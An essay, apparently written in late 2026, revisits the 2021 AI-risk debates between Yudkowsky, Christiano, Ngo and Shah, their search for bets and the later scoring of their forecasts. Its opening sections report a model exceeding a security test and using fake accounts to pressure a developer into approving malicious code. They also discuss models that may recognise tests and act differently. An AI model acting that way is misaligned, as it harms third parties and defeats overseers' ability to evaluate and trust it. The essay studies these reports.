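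In a different case, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one run, it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

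Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems. The first was motivated reasoning, in which a model reasons its way to whatever conclusion suits its task, and the second was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow goal. This is much closer to Yudkowsky's scenario, because Anthropic had already described both problems in documents it published with earlier models, and the behaviour came back in a more serious form. Better security can stop a test from reaching the internet, but only a change in the models would deal with the two alignment problems.

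There may have been such a change, since newer models behaved better when Anthropic and the institute ran them through similar situations. But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether better training improved the models or the models were better at noticing that they were in a test. This is a practical case of the problem Soares raised in 2021, because a model that has improved and a model that recognises the test produce the same transcripts. Tools that read a model's internal activity might eventually distinguish the two, as they did in part for Claude Opus 4.6.

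In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may notice tests more often than the company believes. Shah had given Yudkowsky very similar reasons for doubting that practice on weaker systems helps.

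METR reviewed this part of the report in October, and one of the reviewers, Beth Barnes, had taken part in the 2021 conversations. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. This was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

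That verdict is a problem for anyone who hopes to rely on practice, because models that are safe only because they are weak will stop being safe as they improve. Their record of safe operation is little evidence of what will happen after that. Shah could answer that the companies have learned a great deal about how their models fail, and the incidents support this. But so far the companies have been slower to learn how to prevent those failures.

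METR's second review, from November, covered AI that speeds up AI research, and the reviewers had far more access to private data than for the first. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

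## Why did the participants find so few bets?

Nobody in 2021 could observe a dangerous AI, so the participants looked for nearer-term events on which their predictions differed. A bet makes each side name a number in advance, which leaves less room to explain away a wrong prediction. They searched for hours, and Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on one bet, about the Mathematical Olympiad.

### What consequentialism had predicted

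In his third session with Yudkowsky, in September, Ngo asked which successful predictions supported expected utility theory, the mathematics of choice behind Yudkowsky's idea of consequentialism. Yudkowsky first offered the Apollo programme as evidence, saying that evolution trained creatures to run around the savannah and they also went to the Moon. Ngo said he wanted predictions. Yudkowsky replied that the theory predicts that people want some things more than others, and that someone who wants money will look for a way round a regulation that stops them making it.

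Ngo objected that everybody knew these things already. Yudkowsky compared them to the most obvious prediction of evolutionary psychology, that people enjoy sex. He argued that this prediction impresses nobody because it is common sense, but without evolution there is no reason why animals shouldn't prefer rolling down hills. Ngo accepted that fitting known facts counts for something, but he said people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits data they have already seen. He thought testing the theory on new data was almost the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky pointed out that there were only two major examples of general optimization to learn from, natural selection and humans, and everyone had already seen both.

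Yudkowsky and Ngo continued in public comments after MIRI published the log, and Shah and Yudkowsky reprint the exchange. Yudkowsky said that his idea was more like probability theory than like Newton's theory of gravity. It makes sense to ask Newton how he knows that the planets follow his equations, he argued, but it would be odd to ask him for a valuable object that calculus had produced. Ngo answered that he first wanted to know whether the abstraction made sense at all. He gave the example of the financier George Soros's theory of "reflexivity", which is about how investors' beliefs affect the markets those beliefs concern. If Soros said that some event was a prediction of reflexivity, Ngo couldn't check, because the idea isn't defined well enough for anyone else to derive predictions from it. Ngo would have preferred a full explanation of consequentialism, and was asking for predictions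 as a fallback.

Yudkowsky is right about the mathematics, since no experiment could refute a theorem about consistent choice. But he also claimed that the first AGIs will resemble the agents in the theorem closely enough to resist correction, which is a claim about the world. Ngo's question matters here because he and Yudkowsky applied the concept of consequentialism differently. Ngo mentioned that people often feel, without thinking about the consequences, that they mustn't kill. Yudkowsky said that such people are failing to notice the consequentialist structure of their own minds. He may be right, but if a person who ignores consequences still counts as a consequentialist, an outsider can't easily say which behaviour would count against the theory. Two people who disagree about that would also disagree about who had won a bet.

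### Christiano asks for a surprise

Christiano wanted Yudkowsky to do something simpler and name a result that would surprise only one of them. On 21 September, in the log by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he asked for a "before-end-of-days prediction" about how AI would come to look different from earlier technologies. He was willing to bet on almost any quantity. The next day he said this willingness came largely from frustration, because Yudkowsky kept suggesting that reality surprises people like Christiano.

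In her next log with Christiano and Yudkowsky, Cotra proposed taking a set of AI benchmarks and betting on how many would break above their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky expected this to fail. He predicted that he would point to a trend, such as the shrinking time AI needs to get from human level to far above it, and Christiano would happily bet that it would continue. Yudkowsky imagined himself protesting, "No that is MY trend". Each thought his own view fitted the present world, so both would look at the same graphs and make roughly the same forecast. Christiano replied that this would be fine, provided Yudkowsky stopped saying that the evidence already counted against Christiano.

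Yudkowsky preferred to start from the end and work backwards. He would feel he was living in Christiano's world if somebody spent $10 trillion on training one model, or if fairly good programmers ordinarily earned $20 million a year. He repeated the list in a comment under Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), but lowered the salary to $10 million and added a third item, a world economy that doubles within some four-year period before the world ends.

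Christiano disowned two of the three. He didn't expect many programmers ever to earn $10 million, and he expected people to have faced the risk from misaligned AI well before anyone spent $10 trillion on a single model. He did expect the fast growth, and offered to bet on it. Under his terms, Yudkowsky would win once it was clear there was no time left for four years of progress, for example if the economy grew by 50 per cent in one year after growing by less than 10 per cent the year before. Christiano wasn't happy with these terms, because Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending, and would then get his money only just before the end.

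Yudkowsky had seen the same flaw in his own list, which gave only Christiano ways to win. He therefore suggested an event that would favour his own side, a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis before AI had noticeably sped up the economy. Christiano put the chance of a proof before sustained growth of 7 per cent a year at one in three, and guessed that Yudkowsky would say over 90 per cent. Yudkowsky put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at about 65 per cent if AGI was fairly far off, and 40 per cent if it was within about five years, because people in a hurry might not get round to it. The two estimates weren't for quite the same event, but on Yudkowsky's lower figure a proof would have favoured his view over Christiano's by only 6 to 5. Christiano added that he wouldn't find a proof very surprising anyway. In November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof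 that Alpöge had found with Claude. The International Monetary Fund had forecast world growth of only 3.3 per cent for that year.

Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to a bet when they discussed single inventions. Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever new idea improved results more than spending four times as much on computing. By his reading of the original paper, the Transformer had easily beaten that in 2017, with a gain of about 100-fold for English-to-German translation and 10-fold for English-to-French, though he warned that he knew little about machine translation. He didn't expect more gains of that size in crowded fields, but Yudkowsky did. To bet on this, they had to agree on what counts as a clever idea. Yudkowsky asked about a case in which 100 startups spend $10 billion between them and one of them, with $100 million, finds a tenfold improvement. Christiano counted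 that as an innovation, because it took little work compared with what the field had already done. He also wanted to compare the new system with its rivals at the time, on a measure people had been trying hard to improve.

This looks like the best chance they missed. It concerned their actual disagreement, either of them could have won, and a few years would have been enough to settle it. The Olympiad bet could also go either way and be settled in a few years, but it didn't concern the actual disagreement. Christiano wrote that it was little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because theorem-proving had never been one. They had also looked for something that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could make a bold prediction too, but had found no clean disagreement that would resolve in time.

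### Shah's offer

On 7 November Yudkowsky told Shah that optimists usually start out with a bright idea, discover that the problem is harder than they thought, and become the pessimists who tell younger people that things are not that easy. Shah asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to bet on that, since it sounded like a prediction about real people in the near future. Yudkowsky had not finished his point, which was that with AI, the failure that would teach the optimists this kills everyone. He added that he was describing attitudes he could already see, and didn't know how they could bet on those. Shah withdrew the offer. He had wanted to bet on whether alignment researchers would become more pessimistic as they tried ideas and saw them fail, and nobody can bet on that if the failure kills everyone.

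Shah probably gave up too soon. Alignment ideas also fail on weak systems, where people survive the failure, and Yudkowsky agreed a few minutes later that early failures are informative. Someone could have asked the same fifty researchers every year how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Their answers would have been some evidence, though hard to interpret, because fast progress in capabilities could make researchers more pessimistic even if their alignment ideas were working.

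In that conversation, Yudkowsky also said that people should become pessimistic enough now that later surprises are equally likely to be good or bad, instead of waiting for events to make them more pessimistic. A list of his own surprises over several years would show whether he had met that standard, because mostly good surprises would mean he had been too pessimistic.

### Getting paid before the end

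An ordinary bet on extinction is useless to the person who expects it, because nobody will be around to pay. Yudkowsky had already made a bet that avoids this problem because he was paid first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan announced in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2017) that he had paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if there are still biological humans on the surface of the Earth on 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky had noticed that Caplan had never lost a public bet, and he had Caplan state in the announcement that Yudkowsky was trying to use this record to save the world.

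Yudkowsky gains $100 if the world ends by 2030 and loses $100 if it doesn't, so without interest the bet breaks even at a 50 per cent chance of doom. Cotra misread the odds as 2 to 1, and concluded that Yudkowsky put the chance above two-thirds. Interest lowers the break-even probability a good deal over 13 years. If money earns a return of *r* a year after inflation, $100 grows to 100(1 + *r*)^13. Yudkowsky comes out ahead on average if this is more than 200(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that AI ends the world by 2030.

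| Real return per year | What $100 becomes by 2030 | Probability of doom at which the bet breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | 50% |
| 2% | $129 | 35% |
| 4% | $167 | 17% |
| 5.5% | $201 | about 0% |

The last row explains why Caplan called it mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 per cent. He considered doom even less likely than rates that high. The row also shows why the bet reveals little about Yudkowsky's expectations. Somebody who could otherwise borrow only at a high rate might accept the same terms as a cheap loan, without expecting a catastrophe.

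A shorter bet reveals more about how likely the bettor thinks doom is. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a repeat with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe $500, again adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. That is less than four years away, so at a real return of 4 per cent Colbourn needs a chance of doom above 40 per cent to come out ahead. Caplan also remarks that he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years, which he thinks pessimists would do if they took their own view seriously. This inference is too hasty, because someone who puts the chance of doom at 30 per cent still sees a 70 per cent chance of having to repay the loan.

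A prepaid bet, which gives the pessimist the money early, would not have helped Christiano and Yudkowsky much. Such a bet is about whether the world ends by a certain date, and they disagreed mostly about what would happen before then. Yudkowsky also wanted credibility more than money, and he wanted it while there was "still a year or two left" for people to act on his warnings. A prepaid bet could not show that he was right until it was too late for them to act.

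### Vague forecasts and missing records

Yudkowsky often said that the future is hard to predict, which implies spreading probability over many outcomes. A forecaster who does this is rarely badly wrong. Suppose Christiano gives 80 per cent to next year's score on some benchmark falling in a narrow range, and Yudkowsky gives it 50 per cent. A score inside the range favours Christiano by 8 to 5, which hardly anyone would notice. After five such years he would be ahead by about 10 to 1. The broad forecaster eventually loses, but only if both of them write down their probabilities and somebody counts the uneventful years too.

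Yudkowsky was reluctant to give numbers. When Ngo asked how likely it was that what Yudkowsky called a miracle would save people, he said he didn't find probabilities especially helpful there and probably wouldn't publish one. When pressed a little, he said less than 10 per cent. In the November log with Yudkowsky, Christiano objected that Yudkowsky couldn't gain much by citing a striking result unless he had given it a higher probability beforehand than Christiano had.

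One reader of the debates summarised Christiano's position as being that Yudkowsky should either stop counting AlphaGo in his favour or offer bets on similar future events. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, posted on LessWrong on 20 May 2022, similarly criticised Yudkowsky for talking as though he regularly saw things coming before other forecasters did, without a public set of scored forecasts to support this. A reply a few hours later linked to the Olympiad bet, which was a numerical forecast, but it was only one and hadn't resolved yet.

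The critics had a good case that there was no track record, though that doesn't amount to a record of failure. Yudkowsky had already argued to Ngo that people often have to act without a tested theory. Someone lost in a forest tries to work out which way is north, but shouldn't walk as confidently as someone with a map. Yudkowsky said he had lowered his own confidence for this reason, and that if alignment were a matter of thermodynamics he would simply have told Ngo that the machine couldn't work. But he still thought disaster was nearly certain unless something unexpected intervened, which is a lot of confidence to have without a tested theory.

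### Ngo's 15 per cent

Ngo thought the problem was more fundamental than the choice of bets. For years Yudkowsky had written about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly makes itself smarter, but then deep learning produced powerful systems without it. Ngo took this as a warning that powerful abstractions tend to matter less when applied to a messy world. Yudkowsky still believed his argument that self-improvement would carry an AI far beyond people once it was good enough. He thought he had missed a duller way to reach the earlier stages, which was to use huge numbers of chips. He compared himself to a company that prepares for a million users and then fails because it can't hire enough programmers to build the app.

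Ngo replied that a correct argument about the wrong subject becomes incorrect if someone assumes that nothing else will matter first. Yudkowsky agreed. Ngo suspected that consequentialism would similarly prove true of extremely capable minds but a poor guide to the AIs that come before them. Yudkowsky answered that "the world is messy" doesn't show in which direction a forecast is wrong. Even if another surprise was likely, he saw no reason to expect one that made alignment easier.

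On 12 November Ngo wrote that the debate had moved him about 15 per cent of the way towards Yudkowsky's position. Most of the shift came from Yudkowsky's arguments about how hard it would be for people to coordinate, rather than from the long discussions of how intelligence works. He didn't find Yudkowsky's intuitions about intelligence too implausible, but he thought they weren't compelling enough to support so much of the argument. He thought that he and Yudkowsky treated high-level abstractions differently, in ways that were hard even to pin down, and he expected further debate to run into the same difference. He suggested that people should instead try to understand Yudkowsky's way of thinking well enough to reach his conclusions for themselves, and then look for new explanations that would make the disagreements clearer.

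## How have the predictions turned out?

Christiano and Yudkowsky's one agreed bet came due in July 2025, and Yudkowsky won it. The bet was about whether an AI built before that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) could win gold, within the contestants' time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. The IMO is a yearly contest for school pupils. On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems worth 7 points each. Roughly one contestant in twelve wins gold.

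In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, posted in February 2022, Christiano put the chance at 8 per cent. Yudkowsky had put it at 16 per cent or more, and said he would have to look into it before saying how much more. Christiano also gave a 4 per cent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those contests. Yudkowsky never gave a figure for that.

### The stakes

Yudkowsky and Christiano bet for credit as forecasters, which Christiano counted in bits. If one forecaster gives an outcome probability *p* and the other gives it *q*, the first gains log₂(*p*/*q*) bits when it happens. Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold 16 per cent and Christiano gave it 8, so a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky log₂(16/8), or one bit. If no AI won gold, an outcome Christiano gave 92 per cent and Yudkowsky 84, Christiano would earn log₂(92/84), about an eighth of a bit.

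Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want to claim more than one bit after a win. He asked him to name a higher probability in advance if so, because a higher figure would also cost more if no AI won gold:

| Yudkowsky's probability of gold | His gain if an AI won gold | Christiano's gain if none did |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 1.0 bit | 0.13 bits |
| 30% | 1.9 bits | 0.39 bits |
| 50% | 2.6 bits | 0.88 bits |

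Yudkowsky did not change his figure, and Christiano treated it as exactly 16 per cent. Christiano had first written that if Yudkowsky won, someone who had trusted them equally should give Yudkowsky's views twice as much weight as Christiano's. A reader objected that neither had put much effort into the question, and suggested a change of about 5 per cent instead. Christiano largely agreed and moved the sentence to a footnote.

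He also wrote down how a gold medal would change his views. His probability of a hard takeoff would rise from 30 to about 50 per cent, because he would take the result as evidence that progress depended more on who chose to make an effort and less on gradual increases in model size. His probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, would rise from 25 to about 40 per cent.

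If Christiano's overall chance of a gold medal was 8 per cent and half of that came from worlds with a hard takeoff, he must have put the chance at about 13 per cent in those worlds (0.5 × 8 ÷ 0.3) and about 6 per cent in the others. Four years without a gold medal should then have lowered his probability of a hard takeoff only from 30 to 28 per cent. So Yudkowsky stood to gain much more from this bet than Christiano did, which is normal when both sides think an event unlikely.

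Christiano expected to learn little else from the result. He thought he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems, so the result would not settle any deep question about intelligence. There was almost no earlier trend to extrapolate, and theorem-proving mattered too little to the economy to test his views about investment.

Other people thought a gold medal was more likely than Yudkowsky or Christiano did. One reader put the probability at 30 per cent. Another set up a public play-money market on Manifold, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, and a third soon pushed its probability down from 58 to 40 per cent. Someone who had said 40 per cent in 2022 would have scored 1.3 bits better than Yudkowsky and 2.3 bits better than Christiano. Yudkowsky won because he had given the medal a higher probability than Christiano had, though his own odds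 were still about five to one against.

### Silver in 2024 and gold in 2025

In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. They scored 28 points, one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. According to the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who helped judge the solutions, when a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, AlphaProof made several hundred guesses, eliminated most of them with simple counterexamples, and worked on the few that remained.

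This result did not count under the terms of the bet, because Christiano had ruled out credit for silver and the systems had exceeded the time limit. He had put the chance of a silver or bronze medal at about 20 per cent, after very little thought. But the result made a gold medal the following year look far more likely, and it prompted him to specify on Manifold what he would accept.

Under his conditions, a company had to choose its software and have its computers in place by 15 July 2025, and it could not adjust the system after seeing the problems. The AI could write many draft proofs but had to submit one for each problem, with no partial credit. A company could not prepare a hundred systems and report only the one that won. It could grade its own entry, as long as the grading looked defensible.

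On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Google DeepMind did the same two days later. Each company's model solved five of the six problems for 35 points, the threshold for gold. Both models worked from the official problem statements, wrote ordinary mathematical prose, and kept to the contestants' time limits. OpenAI's model had no tools or internet access, and three former medallists graded each of its proofs and agreed on the scores. The Olympiad's coordinators graded the proofs from Google's model. Google had given its model a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints on how to approach the contest.

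The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results too closely with each other or with the students' results. A team leader could get a higher score from the same six students by letting them work together and submitting only their best answer. Tao's warning matters for ranking the two models but has little bearing on the bet, because Christiano's conditions allowed a system to choose among its own drafts. Christiano confirmed that the event had happened, and the market resolved to yes. The 2026 Olympiad fell outside the bet. That November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had found with Claude, a result far beyond any contest problem.

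### The hardest problem

Christiano had meant his 4 per cent as the bolder claim. He thought gold depended too much on luck, because a program might win it in a year with several mechanical problems. He chose a rule in advance to avoid arguing later about which problem was hardest. It would normally be problem 6, but problem 3 would count instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.

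The exception applied in 2024, because problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. Problem 3 therefore counted as the hardest, and neither DeepMind system solved it, so the event given a 4 per cent chance did not happen that year. AlphaProof did solve problem 6, but it exceeded the time limit, so its solution would not have counted even without the exception.

In 2025 the rule picked problem 6 because it was a combinatorics problem. It was the only problem that neither company's model solved, and OpenAI's Alexander Wei reported that the model "knew" it had no correct solution. No AI had solved the chosen problem in 2022 or 2023 either, so the event that Christiano had given a 4 per cent chance did not happen.

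Christiano was right about where AI would struggle. In 2022, a reader who had won a silver medal at the Olympiad described a similar outcome using the 2015 paper. The reader suggested that specialised solvers might manage five of its problems, giving an AI 35 points without any ability to do the combinatorics in problem 6. Christiano deserves only modest credit for his 4 per cent forecast, though. When another reader pointed out that some hard-looking problems are easy for machines, he estimated a 10 per cent chance that an inequality of that kind would come up in the hardest position at some point, and a 50 per cent chance that a serious effort would then solve it. Those two estimates alone imply a 5 per cent chance of success, which is already higher than his forecast.

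He was wrong about which method would succeed. He had worried most about a traditional theorem prover getting lucky in a year with a low threshold, and thought a language model was very unlikely to be able to do hard, improvised combinatorics, but the winners were language models writing prose. They had some luck with the exam, since one difficulty rating put five of the six problems at a moderate level or below for the first time in twenty years.

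Christiano later gave two reasons for his low figure. First, he had been an Olympiad contestant in 2008, and he thought people tend to overestimate how hard their own subject is for machines. His initial reaction in 2021 was that gold was much more than five years away, and he raised his estimate that same week after looking at old problems and medal thresholds, without any news about AI. Second, he wrote that public AI progress in mathematics since then had been close to the 90th percentile of what he had expected. The first reason makes the bet a poorer test of his theory of AI progress, since it concerns how he judged Olympiad problems. The second is harder to dismiss because it concerns the speed of progress itself.

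### One clever idea or a crowded race

The way the companies won gold partly supports each side in the larger dispute. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that Wei, with a small team, had pursued a research idea few people believed in and got a result even fewer thought possible. This is fairly close to what Yudkowsky described on 5 November 2021 in his discussion with Christiano. He expected the end of the world to begin when somebody adds a missing gear and things start to happen, perhaps slowly at first, rather than when somebody turns up a dial by 50 per cent a year so that everything happens 50 per cent faster.

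He was then drafting a story of how such an ending might go if it started in 2025. In the first version, Google published a technique that made training very large networks about ten times faster. In the revised version, the published gain looked like only 20 per cent, but the technique let another project get continuous learning from experience to work for the first time. He didn't offer the story as a forecast and said the tenfold figure was neither essential nor especially likely. The new training methods of 2024 and 2025 did make some nearly impossible tasks possible, though expensive, and he thought this kind of change was the most dangerous.

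But two companies with different methods reached the same score in the same week, as Christiano would expect in a crowded field. In November 2021 he also said that his view would be seriously challenged if a major application of AI came from a clever insight in an area where few people were working. Few people were working on mathematical reasoning then, but by 2025 the richest laboratories were competing in it. The gold medal therefore supports Yudkowsky on how suddenly an ability can appear and Christiano on who will have it. I think it is weaker evidence for a hard takeoff than Christiano's planned increase in his probability from 30 to 50 per cent suggests, mainly because no single group pulled ahead.

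### Text-trained models

Yudkowsky's largest technical error was probably about language models. In a discussion with Shah on 13 November 2021, he said he expected that "unelaborated giant transformer stacks" trained on internet text would not learn to reason about engineering as well as a smart human before the world ended. He asked Shah to imagine that people tried descendants of GPT-4 and never got them to write out reasoning that led to an interesting new design. In the same scenario, an imaginary successor to MuZero, which he called Living Zero, kept getting better at designing complicated things.

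His reason was that people learn to investigate causes by playing with Lego, and their ancestors practised on flint handaxes, so each step prepares for a slightly harder one. He doubted that a network that saw only the finished text would find a similar series of small steps. Without those steps, training could not teach it the patterns of thought that had produced the text.

Shah disagreed. He thought training on text and human feedback would eventually reach the "deep patterns". He would have been especially surprised if no fairly simple method, such as imitating a person who reasons well, could reach them using text alone. But he agreed that the crude version they were discussing was unlikely to be competitive.

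Shah also expected researchers to find a way to give networks adaptive computation time, which lets a system think longer about harder problems. He noted that people had worked on this for years without much success. The prediction came true in a slightly different form. Shah was thinking of changes inside the network, but the reasoning models that appeared from 2024 spend more time on a hard problem by writing more text before they answer. According to Brown, OpenAI's first such model thought for seconds, and the one that won gold thought for hours.

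Yudkowsky's expectation was essentially wrong. Descendants of GPT-3 write out reasoning that leads to new mathematics and do much practical software engineering, and nothing descended from MuZero overtook them. However, he had said that his expectation might not hold if small design changes made a system more than a stack of transformers, even if its makers still called it GPT-5. He was also talking about models trained on text and then on human judgements, while the later models trained heavily on tasks that a computer can check, much as MuZero learned from winning and losing. The successful approach therefore combined elements of both lines of research. Shah was closer, but he too underestimated how competitive the text-based approach would be.

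Whether these models have found the deep patterns is unresolved, because neither side said what would count as finding one. Yudkowsky's mistaken prediction also supports the optimists less than it might seem to. He had added that a modified GPT-5 able to do the more powerful kind of work would go wrong in the same ways as Living Zero. If he was right about that, the danger remains, but in a different kind of system. He was wrong about which kind of system would reach that level, and this counts against his judgment of the technology more than against his case on alignment.

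Ngo described an AI that loses track of its experiments over a month to illustrate a safer system, and he didn't predict when such an AI would exist. The description fits early 2026 fairly well, when METR put the best time horizon at more than ten hours. Yudkowsky also counted such limits among his own tactics, so this doesn't distinguish their views. Time horizons have been growing quickly, so the limit Ngo described may last only a few years.

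### The economy, cars and companions

During their third session, Soares summarised how differently Ngo and Yudkowsky pictured the years before the crisis. He suspected that Ngo expected a century of progress in ten years, with everyone suddenly much richer and a couple of warning shots. Yudkowsky expected the crisis to come "the day after tomorrow", with realistic human-like conversations instead of warning shots. As of December 2026, the conversations and several warning shots have happened, but the sudden rise in everyone's wealth has not.

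In their log, Ngo asked Yudkowsky for the most impressive technology that companies would sell before the end. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised by online anime companions that could talk impressively like people, because nobody would need a regulator's approval to release them. Ngo had expected him to name something more advanced. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added an anime companion called Ani to its chatbot. Yudkowsky made a good guess for a good reason. But he can't claim much credit for it, because "I would not be surprised" can hardly turn out wrong, and companies have since sold much more impressive things.

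Yudkowsky did worse on self-driving cars. He told Ngo that he expected AGI to kill everyone before anyone commercialised them. On 14 November he called this incautious, and changed "expect" to "would not be the least bit surprised if" or "would very tentatively guess that". Even the tentative guess was wrong, because by November 2026 Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week in American cities, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). He had thought regulators would take too long to approve the cars, but in this case they moved faster than he expected.

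When Yudkowsky asked for predictions for 2024, Christiano gave quick estimates and warned that he wasn't thinking hard about them. He put the chance that Tesla would have full self-driving by then at one in three. If it didn't, he thought there was a 10 per cent chance that Waymo would have spread to about half of the big American cities. Neither happened in 2024, an outcome his estimates implied was 60 per cent likely (2/3 × 0.9). His estimates did reasonably well, but they don't test the dispute because Yudkowsky gave no figures to compare them with.

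Christiano's median forecast for machine translation was also close. He expected that by 2024 software would translate a conversation in real time about as well as an above-average bilingual speaker typing quickly. He expected speech to work too, with more delay and at a higher cost. OpenAI demonstrated spoken translation of roughly this kind in May 2024. His price estimate of about a cent a word was much too high, since GPT-3 already produced 10,000 words for a dollar, and he had expected Google to have a sizeable lead. Yudkowsky also believed that good translation was within reach, because GPT-3 seemed to understand what it read. People did build it, though he had worried that nobody would bother.

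Spending on training grew as Christiano expected. When discussing the bet, he said that he probably thought a $1 billion training run much more likely than Yudkowsky did, but that such a run would not refute anyone's worldview. In 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that some models then in training cost about that much. Christiano gets little credit over Yudkowsky for this, because Yudkowsky had not given a probability. Christiano's broader expectation of steady improvement also held up, though progress sped up after 2024 and was faster than he had expected.

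Yudkowsky's forecast about the transition itself cannot be judged yet. On 14 November 2021 he wrote that he would be "very pleasantly surprised" by five years in which AI systems could dramatically increase world output and people were really using them for that. He said no single principle ruled this out, but several undramatic things would have to go differently from what he expected. Christiano, by contrast, expected years of fast growth before the most dangerous systems. The five years have not started, because the world economy is still growing at about 3 per cent. If the dramatic growth began in 2027, Yudkowsky could not be clearly wrong until 2032.

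### How governments reacted

Yudkowsky made two guesses about governments that are hard to reconcile. The first was that they would not react. He expected them to prepare for AGI about as much as they had for the mortgage crisis before any mortgages defaulted. He put the probability of no reaction above 50 per cent for any single government, such as the American or British one, but wasn't sure he would go that high for governments in general. He said two cabinet officials from different governments might have a high-level discussion.

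His second guess was that if they did react, they would do so with a "flabbergasting level of incompetence", getting things exactly wrong in some specific way that nobody could predict. He based this on the covid pandemic, when American regulators stopped hospitals from using their own tests while the official tests gave bad results.

Ngo suggested that one could draw a different lesson from the pandemic, that governments will accept enormous losses to restrict a new technology if it carries even a small risk of great harm. He raised this to show that Yudkowsky was choosing the gloomiest interpretation each time, and didn't present it as his main forecast. Yudkowsky answered that if governments behaved this way, there would also be a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, and there was none. When Ngo asked who could have foreseen the severe lockdowns, Yudkowsky admitted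 that he hadn't realised they were an option.

The first guess looks wrong. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI at a summit in Britain. Britain also set up a government institute to test models. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls this a licensing system in practice, although the executive order behind the government's testing framework disclaims any licensing requirement.

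That episode also shows why the second guess is hard to score. Before any catastrophe, a government stopped the use of a new technology within the country where it was made, which is the sort of thing Ngo thought possible. But it used a tool meant for exports, under rules that companies could not easily read in advance, which Yudkowsky could call unpredictably incompetent. Almost any government action has some flaw that would fit his description. To test the guess, somebody would have had to say beforehand what a competent response would look like, and neither of them did.

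### Compared with other forecasters

The participants mostly underestimated what AI would be able to do. Christiano put its chances at the Olympiad too low, and Yudkowsky underestimated what models trained on text could learn. Yudkowsky had already told Karnofsky in November 2021 that years of arguing with Robin Hanson had left him too conservative about timelines and about how early AI would begin to generalise. Wei, whose model won gold for OpenAI, had also underestimated AI. In 2021 he predicted that it would solve 30 per cent of MATH, a set of school-competition problems, by July 2025, and he thought everyone else was being too optimistic.

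The same pattern appears in a wider set of forecasts. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored predictions covering 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and only company leaders overestimated it, though only slightly. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the total was $100 billion by July. Todd was more bullish than most, but he predicted that models would score only 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 per cent in September.

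If nearly everyone expected progress to be slower than it was, Christiano's miss on the Olympiad is weaker evidence against his particular theory. Superforecasters who had never heard his argument that slightly worse versions come first made the same kind of mistake. Yudkowsky gained his bit mostly by spreading his probability more widely. That is a sensible way to forecast a field that keeps surprising people, but it did not require his model of intelligence. It should also have made him slower to rule out GPT's descendants.

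The economy is the main exception to the pattern. AI companies' revenue beat the forecasts while the wider economy grew at an ordinary rate, so someone could have overestimated the speed of economic change while underestimating the technology. Ngo's hope for a century of progress in ten years now depends on how quickly the wider economy catches up.
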